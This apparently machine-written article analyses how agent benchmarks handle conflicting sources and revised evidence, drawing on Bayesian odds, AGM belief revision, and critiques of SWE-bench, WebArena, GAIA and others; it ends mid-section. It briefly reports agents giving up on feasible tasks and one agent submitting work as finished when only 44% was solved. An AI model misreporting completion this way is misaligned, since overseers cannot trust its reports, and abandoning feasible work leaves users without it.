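# Benchmarks for agents that face conflicting sources and changing evidence

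## What it means to weigh conflicting sources and revise a belief

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. In almost any office work, an agent encounters sources that disagree, and sometimes new evidence appears after it has answered. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most well-known benchmarks test whether an agent can find information or complete a procedure. Since 2023, researchers have also built benchmarks for conflicting sources and changing evidence, and these differ considerably in what they count as correct.

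A small case shows what such a test has to capture. A company's web service goes down and comes back. The monitoring log shows an outage of 47 minutes. The manager on duty writes in a message that it lasted four, and a colleague repeats the four in a message of her own. An agent has to fill in the incident report, which has room for one figure. (The clash between log and message comes from Ji, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena*; the colleague is an addition.)

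This is a source conflict, in which two or more sources make claims about the same matter that cannot all be true. Adjudication means weighing the sources to decide which claim to accept, or whether to accept none yet. Suppose the agent enters 47 minutes and an engineer then finds that the log's clock was faulty. If the agent changes its conclusion because of that finding, it has revised a belief. Here, "belief" means what a system's answers or actions show it takes as true, without implying that the system has an inner life.

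### The parts of a benchmark

Each benchmark task gives the agent something to do, such as completing the incident report. The environment is everything the agent can read or change while it works, here a folder with the log and two message channels. The answer key is the answer or end state that counts as correct, and the scorer compares the agent's work with it. Some scorers are short programs that match a figure or inspect a file. Others are language models that check the answer against written criteria.

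In agent evaluations, the AI company Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, and its engineers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader is the logic that scores one aspect of the performance, so a task can have several graders. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including tool calls and intermediate results. The transcript matters for source conflicts because an agent can give the right final answer without noticing the conflict. An agent that read the log but never looked at the messages would also report 47 minutes, and a grader that checks only this figure would give it full marks. Answer keys can also be flawed. Anthropic mentions a system that "failed" an evaluation as written although its solution served the user better.

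A language model needs a harness, which some papers call a framework, to open a log. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. If it shortens old messages to save space, the agent may lose the sentence that contradicts the log. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and either may cause a poor result on conflicting sources.

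### The outage in numbers

Probability theory determines exactly how much each source should count if we assign each one a reliability, meaning the chance that it gives the true duration. Suppose the outage lasted either 47 minutes or 4 minutes, and the agent has no reason to prefer either before reading anything, so the odds for the longer outage start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that the log is 90% reliable and each message is 70% reliable.

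Each report multiplies the odds that the outage was long by a factor, which is the probability of that report if the outage was long divided by its probability if the outage was short. The log shows 47 minutes with probability 0.9 if the outage was long and 0.1 if it was short, so its factor is 9. The manager writes "four" with probability 0.3 if the outage was long and 0.7 if it was short, so his factor is 3/7. The colleague's message has the same factor if she found out for herself. If she only copied the manager, she would have written "four" in either case once he had, so her factor is 1. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

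| Situation | Prior odds | Log | Manager | Colleague | Odds for 47 minutes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages independent | 1 | × 9 | × 3/7 | × 3/7 | 81/49, about 1.65 | 62% |
| Colleague copied | 1 | × 9 | × 3/7 | × 1 | 27/7, about 3.86 | 79% |
| Clock faulty, messages independent | 1 | × 1 | × 3/7 | × 3/7 | 9/49, about 0.18 | 16% |
| Clock faulty, colleague copied | 1 | × 1 | × 3/7 | × 1 | 3/7, about 0.43 | 30% |

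Two independent messages together favour the short outage by 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. That is strong evidence, but the log's 9 to 1 odds against a short outage outweigh it. A simple majority vote would have favoured the short outage.

The last two rows show what a revision involves. The engineer's discovery of the faulty clock is evidence about a source, not about the length of the outage. It removes the log's factor of 9 from the calculation, so the estimate now rests on the messages. An agent can make this revision only if it has kept track of why it believed in the long outage. If it had stored only "47 minutes, fairly sure", it would have no factor to remove. The revised figure also doesn't have to lead to a firm answer. At 30% against 70%, with one manager's word as the only evidence left, an agent might sensibly leave the field open and ask for another record.

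The gap between 62% and 79% comes entirely from how the two messages are related. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, works through cases like this, where a person who would defer to either of two experts learns what both of them think. The right response depends on how the experts are related as well as on how far to trust each one. In an intermediate case, where there is an even chance that the colleague copied, her message has a factor of 0.65/0.85 and the probability of the long outage is 75%.

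Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, states the principle behind the second row in terms of prediction. If anyone could have known with certainty in advance that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of them holding it alone. This applies to the colleague who pastes whatever the manager writes, but not to one who passes on only what she finds credible. If she would forward a true figure 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, her forwarding this one has a factor of 1/2 and is real evidence for the four minutes, even though she measured nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues against Alvin Goldman on related grounds that opinions which are not independent can sometimes add weight. A benchmark author who wants a copy to count for nothing therefore has to make clear that the copying was blind.

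### Accepting new information: the AGM theory

Agents seldom know their sources' reliabilities as numbers like 90% and 70%, and a second line of research on belief revision doesn't require them. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a logical model of belief change, called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the model and its descendants still form the core of the field.

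In AGM theory an agent's beliefs are a set of sentences *K* that already contains everything that follows logically from it. The agent can add a sentence *p* and remove nothing (expansion, *K* + *p*), or remove a sentence (contraction, *K* ÷ *p*). In a revision, *K* \* *p*, the agent adds *p* and removes whatever would contradict it. Revision combines the other two operations, since the agent first gives up the negation of *p* and then adds *p*:

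*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

On this theory, any reasonable method of revision should satisfy a list of postulates. Success requires that the new set contain *p*. Consistency requires that the new set contain no contradiction, unless *p* is itself contradictory. Inclusion and Vacuity keep the change small. Under Inclusion, the agent believes only what *K* and *p* together imply. Under Vacuity, the agent keeps all of *K* if *p* does not contradict it. The two remaining basic postulates are more technical and require that the new set, like *K*, contain all its own consequences and that logically equivalent inputs lead to the same result. In short, the agent accepts the new information, stays consistent and gives up as little as possible.

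Suppose the agent believes that the outage lasted four minutes and that the company owes customers a refund exactly when an outage exceeds 15 minutes. It therefore believes that no refund is due. Now it accepts that the outage lasted 47 minutes. It must give up its belief that the outage lasted four minutes, along with either the refund rule or the conclusion that no refund is due. Logic alone doesn't determine which of those two to drop. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that the agent keeps general principles and gives up single facts. Under that ranking, the agent keeps the rule and concludes that the company owes a refund.

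The requirement to change beliefs "as little as possible" is weaker than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent can satisfy the AGM postulates for revision even if it discards all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them, keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. Such an agent would learn how long the outage lasted but forget which service went down. Logicians have proposed extra conditions to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

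Success is the most controversial of the basic revision postulates because it requires the agent always to accept new information over its old beliefs. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, describe this policy as "obviously not the right one in every situation" and explain that AGM presuppose a good reason to prefer the new sentence to the old beliefs. The theory does not supply that reason, which limits its use when sources conflict.

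In the outage example, an agent reads the log first and accepts 47 minutes. It then reads the manager's message, treats "the outage lasted four minutes" as new information, and switches. Had it read the message first, it would have ended with 47. Both runs satisfy the postulates, even though the answer depends on the reading order. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, Almeida and Casals (2026) list this deference to new inputs among the standard criticisms. They add that new information loses its priority once the agent accepts it, so the next message can overturn it. In their account, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson did not set out to model how an agent weighs sources by how much it trusts them.

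Logicians have since developed alternatives. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts an input only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. In merging, the agent treats two bodies of information as equals and combines them selectively. Someone still has to specify which sentences are credible or how to select what to combine. One can also keep the Success postulate and change the input. The agent can safely accept "The manager wrote that the outage lasted four minutes" without deciding whether the manager was right. The probability calculation above likewise takes the reports as given and leaves the duration uncertain.

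### Revising a belief and updating it

Newer information sometimes deserves priority because the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, separate this case from the one AGM had in mind. An agent revises its beliefs when it obtains new information about a static world, and updates them when the world they describe has changed, as when a firm raises an employee's salary by 5% or a robot moves an object. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe updating.

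A standard example shows that the two follow different logics. An agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that the item is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells it instead that a person has just put a book on the table, it should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may have been there all along. In both cases the agent learns that there is a book on the table, but it should end up with different beliefs.

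In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern describe a database that has table 7 in office 1 until a new entry puts it in office 2. An agent that updates infers that someone moved the table, and has no reason to think the old entry was wrong when it was made. They also find the contrast between static and changing worlds somewhat misleading, and they argue that what matters for revision is whether the truth values of sentences stay fixed. "The service is running" can be true at nine o'clock and false at ten, but adding the time, as in "The service was running at nine o'clock", fixes its truth value. Once every sentence includes its time, much of the difference between revising and updating disappears.

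The length of last night's outage is fixed, so if the manager writes "four minutes" after the log has recorded 47, the message's later date is no reason to believe it. Whether the service is up right now can change, so an agent should normally rely on the latest trustworthy reading. Many tests of changing information use questions of this second kind. They can show that an agent keeps its records current, which is useful, but not that it can tell a correction from a mistake.

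Friedman and Halpern point out that both theories also assume an observation carries no information except that the agent should believe its content. They call this assumption strong because most observations also reveal something about how they came about. A manager's message, for example, gives a number, but it also shows who sent it, when, and perhaps why the sender would want the outage to look short.

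### Six checks on a benchmark

These distinctions yield six conditions that a benchmark should meet for its scores to measure adjudication and revision. A benchmark may meet only some of them, and what a high score means depends on which ones it fails.

*Disagreement.* The sources must differ on something the score depends on. A task meets this condition if it asks how long the outage lasted and the log and the messages in the folder give different lengths. If the task asks only who was on duty, and all sources agree about that, the agent can ignore the conflict over the outage's length without losing points.

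Resolving the conflict must require judgment, so no stated or trivial rule may settle it. If the instructions include the sentence "where sources differ, use the log", the agent can follow them without weighing the sources. Unstated rules are harder to spot. For example, the log may always be right in one set of tasks, and the longest document in another. The most common unstated rule is the last-write rule, by which the newest statement about a fact is the correct one. A benchmark author can guard against all of these rules by writing the shortest program that applies each one and checking its score. In the outage tasks, the log should sometimes be wrong for a reason that a careful reader can find.

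*Arrival* requires later evidence to change the right answer after the agent has committed to one, by answering a question or by acting. The news of the faulty clock does this if it comes as a staged update, meaning new evidence that the benchmark releases after a first round of questions. If the news is in the folder from the start, the agent weighs everything once and has nothing to revise. It may well change its mind while reading the files, but without an earlier answer on record, a scorer cannot distinguish an agent that corrected itself from one that was right all along.

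A benchmark should also score *stability*, which means keeping an answer when new information does not affect it. Otherwise, an agent that reverses itself whenever something new appears could do well. Suppose an agent has worked out from a log that an outage lasted 47 minutes, and an engineer then reports that the log's times are in Greenwich time, not local time. The start and end of the outage shift by the same number of hours, so the duration is still 47 minutes. An agent that changes this answer when asked again loses a point. If the benchmark mixes such updates with ones that do require a revision, it also catches agents that ignore all updates.

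*Dependence* means that the answer has to come from the sources in the task. A model can bypass the sources if it already knows the answer. For example, if the outage was a famous one at a large provider, the model may have been trained on press reports about it, and can then give the duration without any documents. Researchers call what a model learned in training its parametric knowledge. A model can also bypass the sources by elimination. When a multiple-choice question offers 47 minutes next to three figures that no document mentions, the agent only needs to look for the figure it has seen. Running the model on the questions without the documents exposes both shortcuts, and the score should fall to what guessing would achieve.

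*Independence*, in contrast, is about how the sources relate to one another. An agent should lose points for counting copies as separate evidence, but in the outage example so far it doesn't. An agent that treats the colleague's message as independent arrives at 62%, and one that recognizes the copy arrives at 79%, but both enter 47 minutes in the report. After the clock turns out to be faulty, they arrive at 16% and 30%, and both enter four, so the mistake can't be detected from the figure alone. Adding a second colleague who copies the same message would expose it. Three independent messages would bring the odds to 9 × (3/7)³, about 0.71 to 1, and the probability of a long outage to 41%, so the agent that counts copies would enter four minutes. The agent that recognizes them would stay at 79% and still enter 47. A benchmark can also ask for the probability itself. Either way, its author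 has to plan for the error, and researchers have built separate experiments on copied reports to do so.

### The claim that established benchmarks leave this out

Ji and colleagues claim that existing benchmarks "assume a static, single-authority information environment", in which the evidence stays the same while the agent works and the agent can take the content of one source, such as a codebase or a database, as true. The benchmarks they criticize include agent benchmarks (SWE-bench, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA) and tests of question answering over fixed texts (HotpotQA, MuSiQue, LongBench and RULER). They make a partial exception for ConflictQA, which contains contradictory claims but provides no new evidence once the model has begun to answer. They qualify their claim about existing benchmarks with "largely" in the abstract but not in the introduction.

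The claim can mean that conflicts and changes never occur in the tasks, or that they occur but the benchmark does not score them separately. For example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest suitable printer may find two web pages with different prices for the same model. The agent has to deal with that conflict, but if the scorer looks only at the final order, trusting the wrong page lowers the total by the same amount as clicking the wrong button or misreading the delivery address. One such task refutes the claim that conflicts never occur, but it does not show that the total measures adjudication.

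The two readings also call for different remedies. Someone has to write new tasks if the existing ones contain no conflict, but if they do, a benchmark's maintainers could mark the tasks in which sources disagree or evidence changes and report results for those tasks separately.

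## Task benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA

The five agent benchmarks that Ji and colleagues criticize date from 2023 and 2024. Each gives an agent a practical job, such as repairing a program, cleaning up a computer or looking up a fact, and mostly scores the final result, which can be a changed program, a new forum post, a deleted file or a short answer. Following one task from start to score in each benchmark shows what determines whether the result is correct and where conflicting sources could come in.

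### Hidden tests as the authority

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users of a project report bugs or request features in "issues", and developers propose fixes in "pull requests", which the maintainers may merge into the project. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether part of the code gives the expected result. They also required at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

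One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reports that an extension formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. The report includes the code the user suspects and examples that reproduce the problem. In principle, the model has the project's entire code from before the fix, but projects average 438,000 lines, so Jimenez and colleagues gave it only selected files. The whole input in this run came to 1,558 lines. The model has to write a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The scorer applies the patch and runs tests the model has not seen. Some failed before the real fix, and others (a median of 51 per task) check that the rest of the program still works. The model solves the task only if all the tests pass.

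SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for such tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test that runs with the setting off. The developers' fix checks the setting first, as a similar function in the code already did. The user's report was accurate but incomplete, and the missing information was in the code.

In SWE-bench, an issue's text can be wrong about the cause of a bug, and it can include comments from users who disagree. The agent then has to decide whom to believe, and it can check their claims against the code. But the score depends only on whether the developers' tests pass, so an agent that checked a mistaken comment and rejected it gets the same mark as one that skipped the comments, if both pass.

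### Scripts that inspect the final state

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, combined eight environments into one benchmark with 1,091 test items.

| Environment | Test items | The agent's job | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 144 | Answer questions about a Linux system or change it | Checking scripts |
| Database | 300 | Query or change tables | A text answer, or a comparison with the correctly changed table |
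| Knowledge graph | 150 | Answer questions from Freebase, a large collection of facts | Overlap with the listed answers |
| Digital card game | 20 | Beat a scripted opponent | Win rate and damage |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 50 | Work out a hidden story by asking questions | Share of the story's key points found |
| House-holding | 50 | Do chores in a simulated home | Whether the agent reached the goal |
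| Web shopping | 200 | Buy a product that fits a description | How well the product's attributes match |
| Web browsing | 177 | Follow instructions on web pages | Share of correct steps |

The instructions for the operating-system tasks include a worked example that asks how many files are in the directory /etc. The agent first lists the directory, but the output is too long and the harness cuts it off. The agent then runs a command that counts the entries, gets 220 and answers "220". It changed its method because it noticed that its information was incomplete, but no source had given it false information. The command also counts subdirectories, so counting only ordinary files would give a smaller number. In a scored task, a series of scripts checks the answer or the state of the system, and the agent succeeds only if every script accepts it, so the scripts would determine which count is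 right.

Two of AgentBench's games come closer to testing belief revision. In the lateral thinking puzzles, the agent is told a strange story and questions a host, played by another language model, who replies "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". A "no" can refute the agent's theory. But Liu and colleagues instruct the host to answer in line with the true story, so the agent has no reason to doubt the answers. In one stage of the card game, the agent must guess each round which card the opponent is hiding in a given position, and a wrong guess gives it evidence for the next one. The score is 0.7 times a measure of games won plus 0.3 times a measure of damage done, so an agent that infers the hidden cards well can score the same as one that guesses badly but attacks well.

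AgentBench's harness can also remove a conflict before the agent notices it. Once a conversation exceeds 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness keeps the first message, drops the oldest of the others and inserts a note with the number dropped.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on a self-hosted online shop, discussion forum, code-sharing site and shop administration system, all filled with data from real counterparts. It also includes a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of the English Wikipedia. A script can reset everything to the same initial state. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates filled in with different names and places.

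In one task, a user wants the agent to ask on the forum whether they need a car in New York City. The agent sees the page's address, its content and the open tabs. It can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and open other addresses. It has to find the forum's New York section, write the post and submit it. A script then finds the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". This check is weak because a post in that section saying that everyone needs a car in NYC would also pass, even though it isn't a question.

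Other WebArena tasks require an answer in words, such as the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders. Depending on the task, the scorer requires an exact match with the answer key, accepts any answer that contains the key, or uses GPT-4 to compare the meanings. The scoring method matters when sources conflict. Suppose the question about the outage were a WebArena task with the key "47 minutes". An agent that answered "47 minutes according to the log, although the manager wrote four" would fail under exact match. It would pass if the answer only had to contain the key, but so would an agent that listed both figures and refused to choose.

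Two people answered each of the information questions, and a third decided when they disagreed. The answer keys contain only the final answers, so they don't show which questions the annotators disagreed on.

WebArena also includes impossible tasks, such as finding a contact number that a shop's site does not give, where the correct response is to say that the task cannot be done. This tests part of adjudication, which sometimes requires an agent to conclude that it cannot accept any answer yet. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it recognized 78% of the impossible tasks but also wrongly gave up on 55% of the feasible ones. Without that instruction, it recognized only 44% of the impossible tasks, but its overall score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%. These tasks involve missing rather than contradictory evidence, but a test with conflicting sources also needs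 a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, or an agent could do well by always declining.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a complete desktop computer. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, with another 43 for Windows. Each task starts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be reset. A setup file downloads documents, opens programs and arranges windows as if someone had been working there. The agent sees a screenshot, a text description of what is on the screen, or both. It controls the mouse and keyboard and can signal that it is waiting, that it has finished or that the task is infeasible.

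In one task, the agent has to delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome. When it stops, the scorer copies the browser's cookie data out of the virtual machine, and a script checks whether any of Amazon's cookies remain. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions for their tasks. An agent also gets credit for correctly declaring a task infeasible.

Some OSWorld tasks concern facts that change, such as a paper's citation count. For these, a script fetches the current value from the web at scoring time. This keeps the answer key up to date, but it also makes the newest figure on one website correct by definition. Citation databases often disagree, so an agent that consulted a different one could lose the point even if it had good reasons for its choice.

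### A fixed answer in GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions for general assistants, each with one short correct answer. Some questions come with a file, and many require the agent to search the open web. According to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' instructions, 165 of the questions have public answers, and the organizers withhold the answers to the other 301.

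In one GAIA question, the agent must work out how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run from the Earth to the Moon at his record pace, with the Moon at its closest. The agent has to look up the distance and the record, do the calculation, round the result and write its answer after the words "final answer". According to *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent built for GAIA, the scorer requires an exact match with the stored answer.

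One GAIA question specifies Wikipedia's page about the Moon as the source for the Moon's closest distance to Earth, though other websites may give a different figure. Another, about the albums of the singer Mercedes Sosa, specifies the 2022 English Wikipedia, and a third names the paper that contains the answer. The question writers seem to have foreseen that sources might differ and named one to avoid the problem. That makes sense if every question needs a single checkable answer, but it means the agent doesn't have to decide which source to trust, as a test of adjudication would require.

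The Kipchoge question doesn't specify which record to use. He set marathon world records in 2018 and 2022, and the second was 30 seconds faster. The distance to the Moon is about 8,450 marathons, so the choice changes the result by about 70 hours, a difference that disappears when the answer is rounded to the nearest thousand hours. An agent that finds both records and works out which one applies therefore gets no more credit than an agent that uses the first one it sees.

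Agents tested on GAIA use live search results, which can differ between runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives this as one reason why an agent may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in another. GAIA's stored answers also stay fixed, so if a page is corrected after the question's author has read it, an agent that reports the corrected fact may be marked wrong.

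### Why the final result is not enough

A total score can hide how well an agent handles conflicting sources. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the sources conflict in ten of them. One agent weighs the sources carefully and solves nine of those ten tasks and 81 of the other 90. A second agent always believes the first source it opens, which is right in five of the ten tasks, and it solves 85 of the other 90. Both agents score 90%. If the maintainers had labeled the ten conflict tasks, they could also have reported scores on those tasks of 90% for the first agent and 50% for the second.

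Even a separate score for the ten tasks could be misleading, because a search engine might list the right source first in all of them. An agent that always accepts the first source would then get full marks. The maintainers could test for this by running each task twice, with the sources in a different order each time. An agent that weighs the sources should give the same answer both times, unless the order itself carries information. None of the five benchmarks includes such a comparison.

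Repeating the same task doesn't solve the problem either, and one common way of counting repeated runs makes it worse. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* describes a measure called Pass@N, the probability that at least one of *N* attempts is correct. If two sources disagree and an agent picks one at random, it is right half the time. With three attempts, its Pass@3 is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, although it has no ability to choose between them. (The report mostly gives results for a single attempt.)

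### Agents do change their minds during a task

A high score on these benchmarks is still some evidence that an agent can revise its beliefs, because an agent that never gave up its first idea would probably fail many difficult tasks. A coding agent may suspect one function, change it, run the project's visible tests and see them fail. If it then looks elsewhere, it has dropped a hypothesis because of evidence. An agent may also find that an issue's text contradicts the code, or that two web pages give different dates, and it has to deal with such conflicts to finish real work.

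The strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks require a revision, which the benchmarks don't record. In the original SWE-bench experiments, models wrote each patch in one attempt from the selected files, without running any code. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks that way, so the tasks it solved don't require an agent to learn from a failed test. A stronger model may solve many more on the first attempt, so scores could rise while the amount of revision falls.

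A failed test is also easy evidence to handle. Tests can be faulty, but an agent is usually right to trust them and change the code. This resembles AGM theory, in which the agent always accepts new information. Adjudication is harder because the agent has to decide whether to accept it.

Transcripts could show how often agents face such decisions, and the benchmarks' creators have examined some, but to answer other questions. Liu and colleagues sorted AgentBench runs by how they ended. In the database environment, 53% ended because the agent broke the required format, and in the knowledge-graph environment, 68% ended because the agent ran out of rounds or kept repeating itself. Zhou and colleagues examined why agents gave up on feasible tasks. Neither group counted how often an agent found contradictory sources or changed its conclusion because of them.

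*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws on 1,750 transcripts of four models working on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. If submitting work means the model considered it finished, the model was wrong in the other 56%. The check's result should lead it to revise that conclusion, but in SWE-bench the run is over by the time the hidden tests fail. A benchmark could instead show the agent the failure as a staged update and score its second attempt separately.

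### High scores and faulty scorers

Agents no longer score as low as they did in the original papers, where the best models solved about 2% of SWE-bench, 14% of WebArena and 12% of OSWorld. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* that the best agents had passed 90% on GAIA by 2025. They warn that agents are rapidly reaching the top scores on existing benchmarks, which then can no longer distinguish the best agents.

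Older benchmarks remain in use, sometimes in modified form. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes an offline version of AgentBench. It replaces web pages with saved snapshots and gives each task a separate extract of the knowledge graph. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it also prevents outside changes from reaching the agent during a task.

Faulty tasks can make an agent's score too high or too low. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later released SWE-bench Verified, an improved version of the benchmark. It was meant to address overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions and software that was hard to set up, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). An overly specific test can reject a patch that fixes the bug in an unexpected way. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*,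 Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that SWE-bench Verified has too few tests to catch all wrong patches. They estimate that flaws in agent benchmarks can make performance look up to 100% better or worse, in relative terms.

WebArena also has a reduced version, WebArena-Lite, with 165 tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on a web agent, justifies using it by saying that many of the original tasks are impossible, since humans completed only 78%. That figure is weak support because half of the failures may reflect human error. Zhou and colleagues had five students attempt one task from each of 170 templates, and they attribute half of the failures to misread instructions, unfinished work and incomplete answers, such as giving a customer's name without the email address the task also asks for.

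A separate problem is contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen a task or its solution in training. The fixes behind SWE-bench's tasks are public, so a model may have learned them. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023. When given the files that needed changing, Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones. Most of the other models also showed little difference, which the researchers found encouraging. But they tested models of that time, and all the original tasks are now old enough for newer models to have seen the fixes. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need to examine the issue's text critically, or even read it closely.

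Jarmak names three conditions under which a passing score supports a claim about what an agent can do. The benchmark must resemble the work in question, the agent must not have seen the solution before or during the task, and the scorer must reject wrong results. Audits have mostly examined scorers and whether agents had seen solutions. For conflicting sources, the main difficulty is making the benchmark resemble the work. Even if agents had never seen the solutions and the tests were flawless, SWE-bench would measure how well agents repair software, and an unknown share of that work involves choosing between sources.

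### An attempt to build conflict into GAIA

Guo and colleagues propose TRACE, a method for automatically making existing tasks harder. One agent examines a task and suggests ways to make it harder. A second agent tries out some of these suggestions with real tools, records each step and writes a new question to fit the solution it found. A third repeats the recorded steps and checks that the reasoning is coherent.

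The instructions for the first agent list six sources of difficulty, starting with conflict between sources. In a suitable task, the agent has to compare three or more reliable sources whose figures, definitions or periods differ naturally rather than by design. The instructions warn against adding sources that only repeat the same fact. The other five are longer chains of evidence, images and scanned documents, specialist subjects, combinations of tools, and logic puzzles.

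Guo and colleagues ran TRACE on GAIA for two rounds and tested four models on the results.

| Model | Original GAIA | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |

All four models did worse on the new tasks, but the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from conflicting sources, because Guo and colleagues don't report results for each kind of difficulty. Some tasks changed subject entirely, such as a question that asked for one number from a paper and became a calculus problem. Guo and colleagues also ran another model on the new tasks and discarded those it could reliably solve, so part of the drop comes from this selection. The sets are also small. The reported percentages fit 73 tasks in the first round and 69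 in the second, although the appendix gives 123 and 73.

The Kipchoge question is among the eight before-and-after pairs in the appendix. The new version asks for the difference between his travel times at the 2018 and 2022 record paces, to the nearest hour. The answer is 70 hours, a difference that was lost to rounding in the old version. The question names both records, so the agent only has to find them and subtract. A question about Mercedes Sosa comes closer to a conflict between sources. It asks how many full years passed between her return from exile and a posthumous award. Guo and colleagues remark that sources may describe the date of her return differently, so an agent might have to choose between them. None of the eight pairs explicitly asks the agent to reconcile sources that contradict each other.

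TRACE also keeps GAIA's scoring. The second agent's instructions require an answer that can be checked by simple text comparison. An agent could reach that answer by reconciling three sources or by opening only the right one. To find out which it did, the designers would need to record which sources conflict on each question and test the agent with different combinations of them.

### The six checks applied

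The table gives a verdict on each benchmark as its designers published it. "By chance" means a task may meet the condition, but nobody planned or marked it.

| Check | SWE-bench | AgentBench | WebArena | OSWorld | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | By chance | Hardly | By chance | By chance | By chance |
| Judgment | By chance | Hardly | By chance | By chance | Often ruled out |
| Arrival | No | Card game only, not scored separately | No | No | No |
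| Stability | For code only | No | No | No | No |
| Dependence | Weak | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Weak |
| Independence | No | No | No | No | No |

Ji and colleagues are right if they mean that these benchmarks don't score conflicts separately, but they go too far if they mean that conflicts cannot occur. "Single-authority" describes the answer keys well, but not everything an agent may read while finding an answer. "Static" doesn't fit GAIA's live web searches or the OSWorld tasks whose answers change.

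GAIA tests judgment between sources the least, because its questions often name the source to use. In the other benchmarks, an agent may occasionally have to decide between sources, but nobody has checked whether a simple rule, such as trusting the first source, would do equally well. Almost none of the benchmarks present new evidence after the agent answers, because the run ends there. In AgentBench's card game, the agent commits to a guess and can correct it in the next round, but the score doesn't separate this from the other skills that help win games.

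SWE-bench has something like a stability check, since a patch must also pass tests for parts of the program that already work. In AGM's terms, the bug report is the new information and these tests penalize unnecessary changes. However, they check the program's behaviour, not whether the agent keeps its earlier conclusions.

Dependence is the condition these benchmarks meet best. A model cannot know from training when a fictional WebArena customer last bought shampoo, and OSWorld requires the agent to change the computer's state. AgentBench's knowledge-graph tasks require the agent to submit the result of a query, so it cannot type an answer from memory. A model could more easily rely on memory in SWE-bench and GAIA, because SWE-bench's fixes and GAIA's facts are public.

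None of the five benchmarks tests whether an agent checks that its sources are independent. An agent answering a GAIA question may find the same figure on ten pages that all copied it from a single source, and count them as ten separate confirmations. The agent loses the point only if the figure is wrong, and even then the score does not show whether the cause was this mistake or an arithmetic error.

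## Fixed-text question answering: HotpotQA, MuSiQue, LongBench and RULER

HotpotQA, MuSiQue, LongBench and RULER, which Ji and colleagues also criticize, test language models on texts that don't change. In most of the tasks, a model receives a question and some documents and answers once, without searching or using tools. The tasks are difficult because the model must combine facts from several passages or find a few sentences in a very long text. An agent needs both abilities to handle sources that disagree, because it has to find the conflicting claims before it can weigh them.

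### A question in two steps

A multi-hop question needs facts from more than one passage, and the reader often needs the first fact to know what to look for next. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected about 113,000 questions meant to be multi-hop for *HotpotQA*. They showed online workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, usually ones joined by a link, and asked for a question that required both. The workers also marked the "supporting facts", the sentences that led to the answer.

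One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect. A sentence in one paragraph gives the reserve's purpose as protecting bonobos, and a sentence in another gives the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". The word "bonobo" connects the two sentences but doesn't appear in the question.

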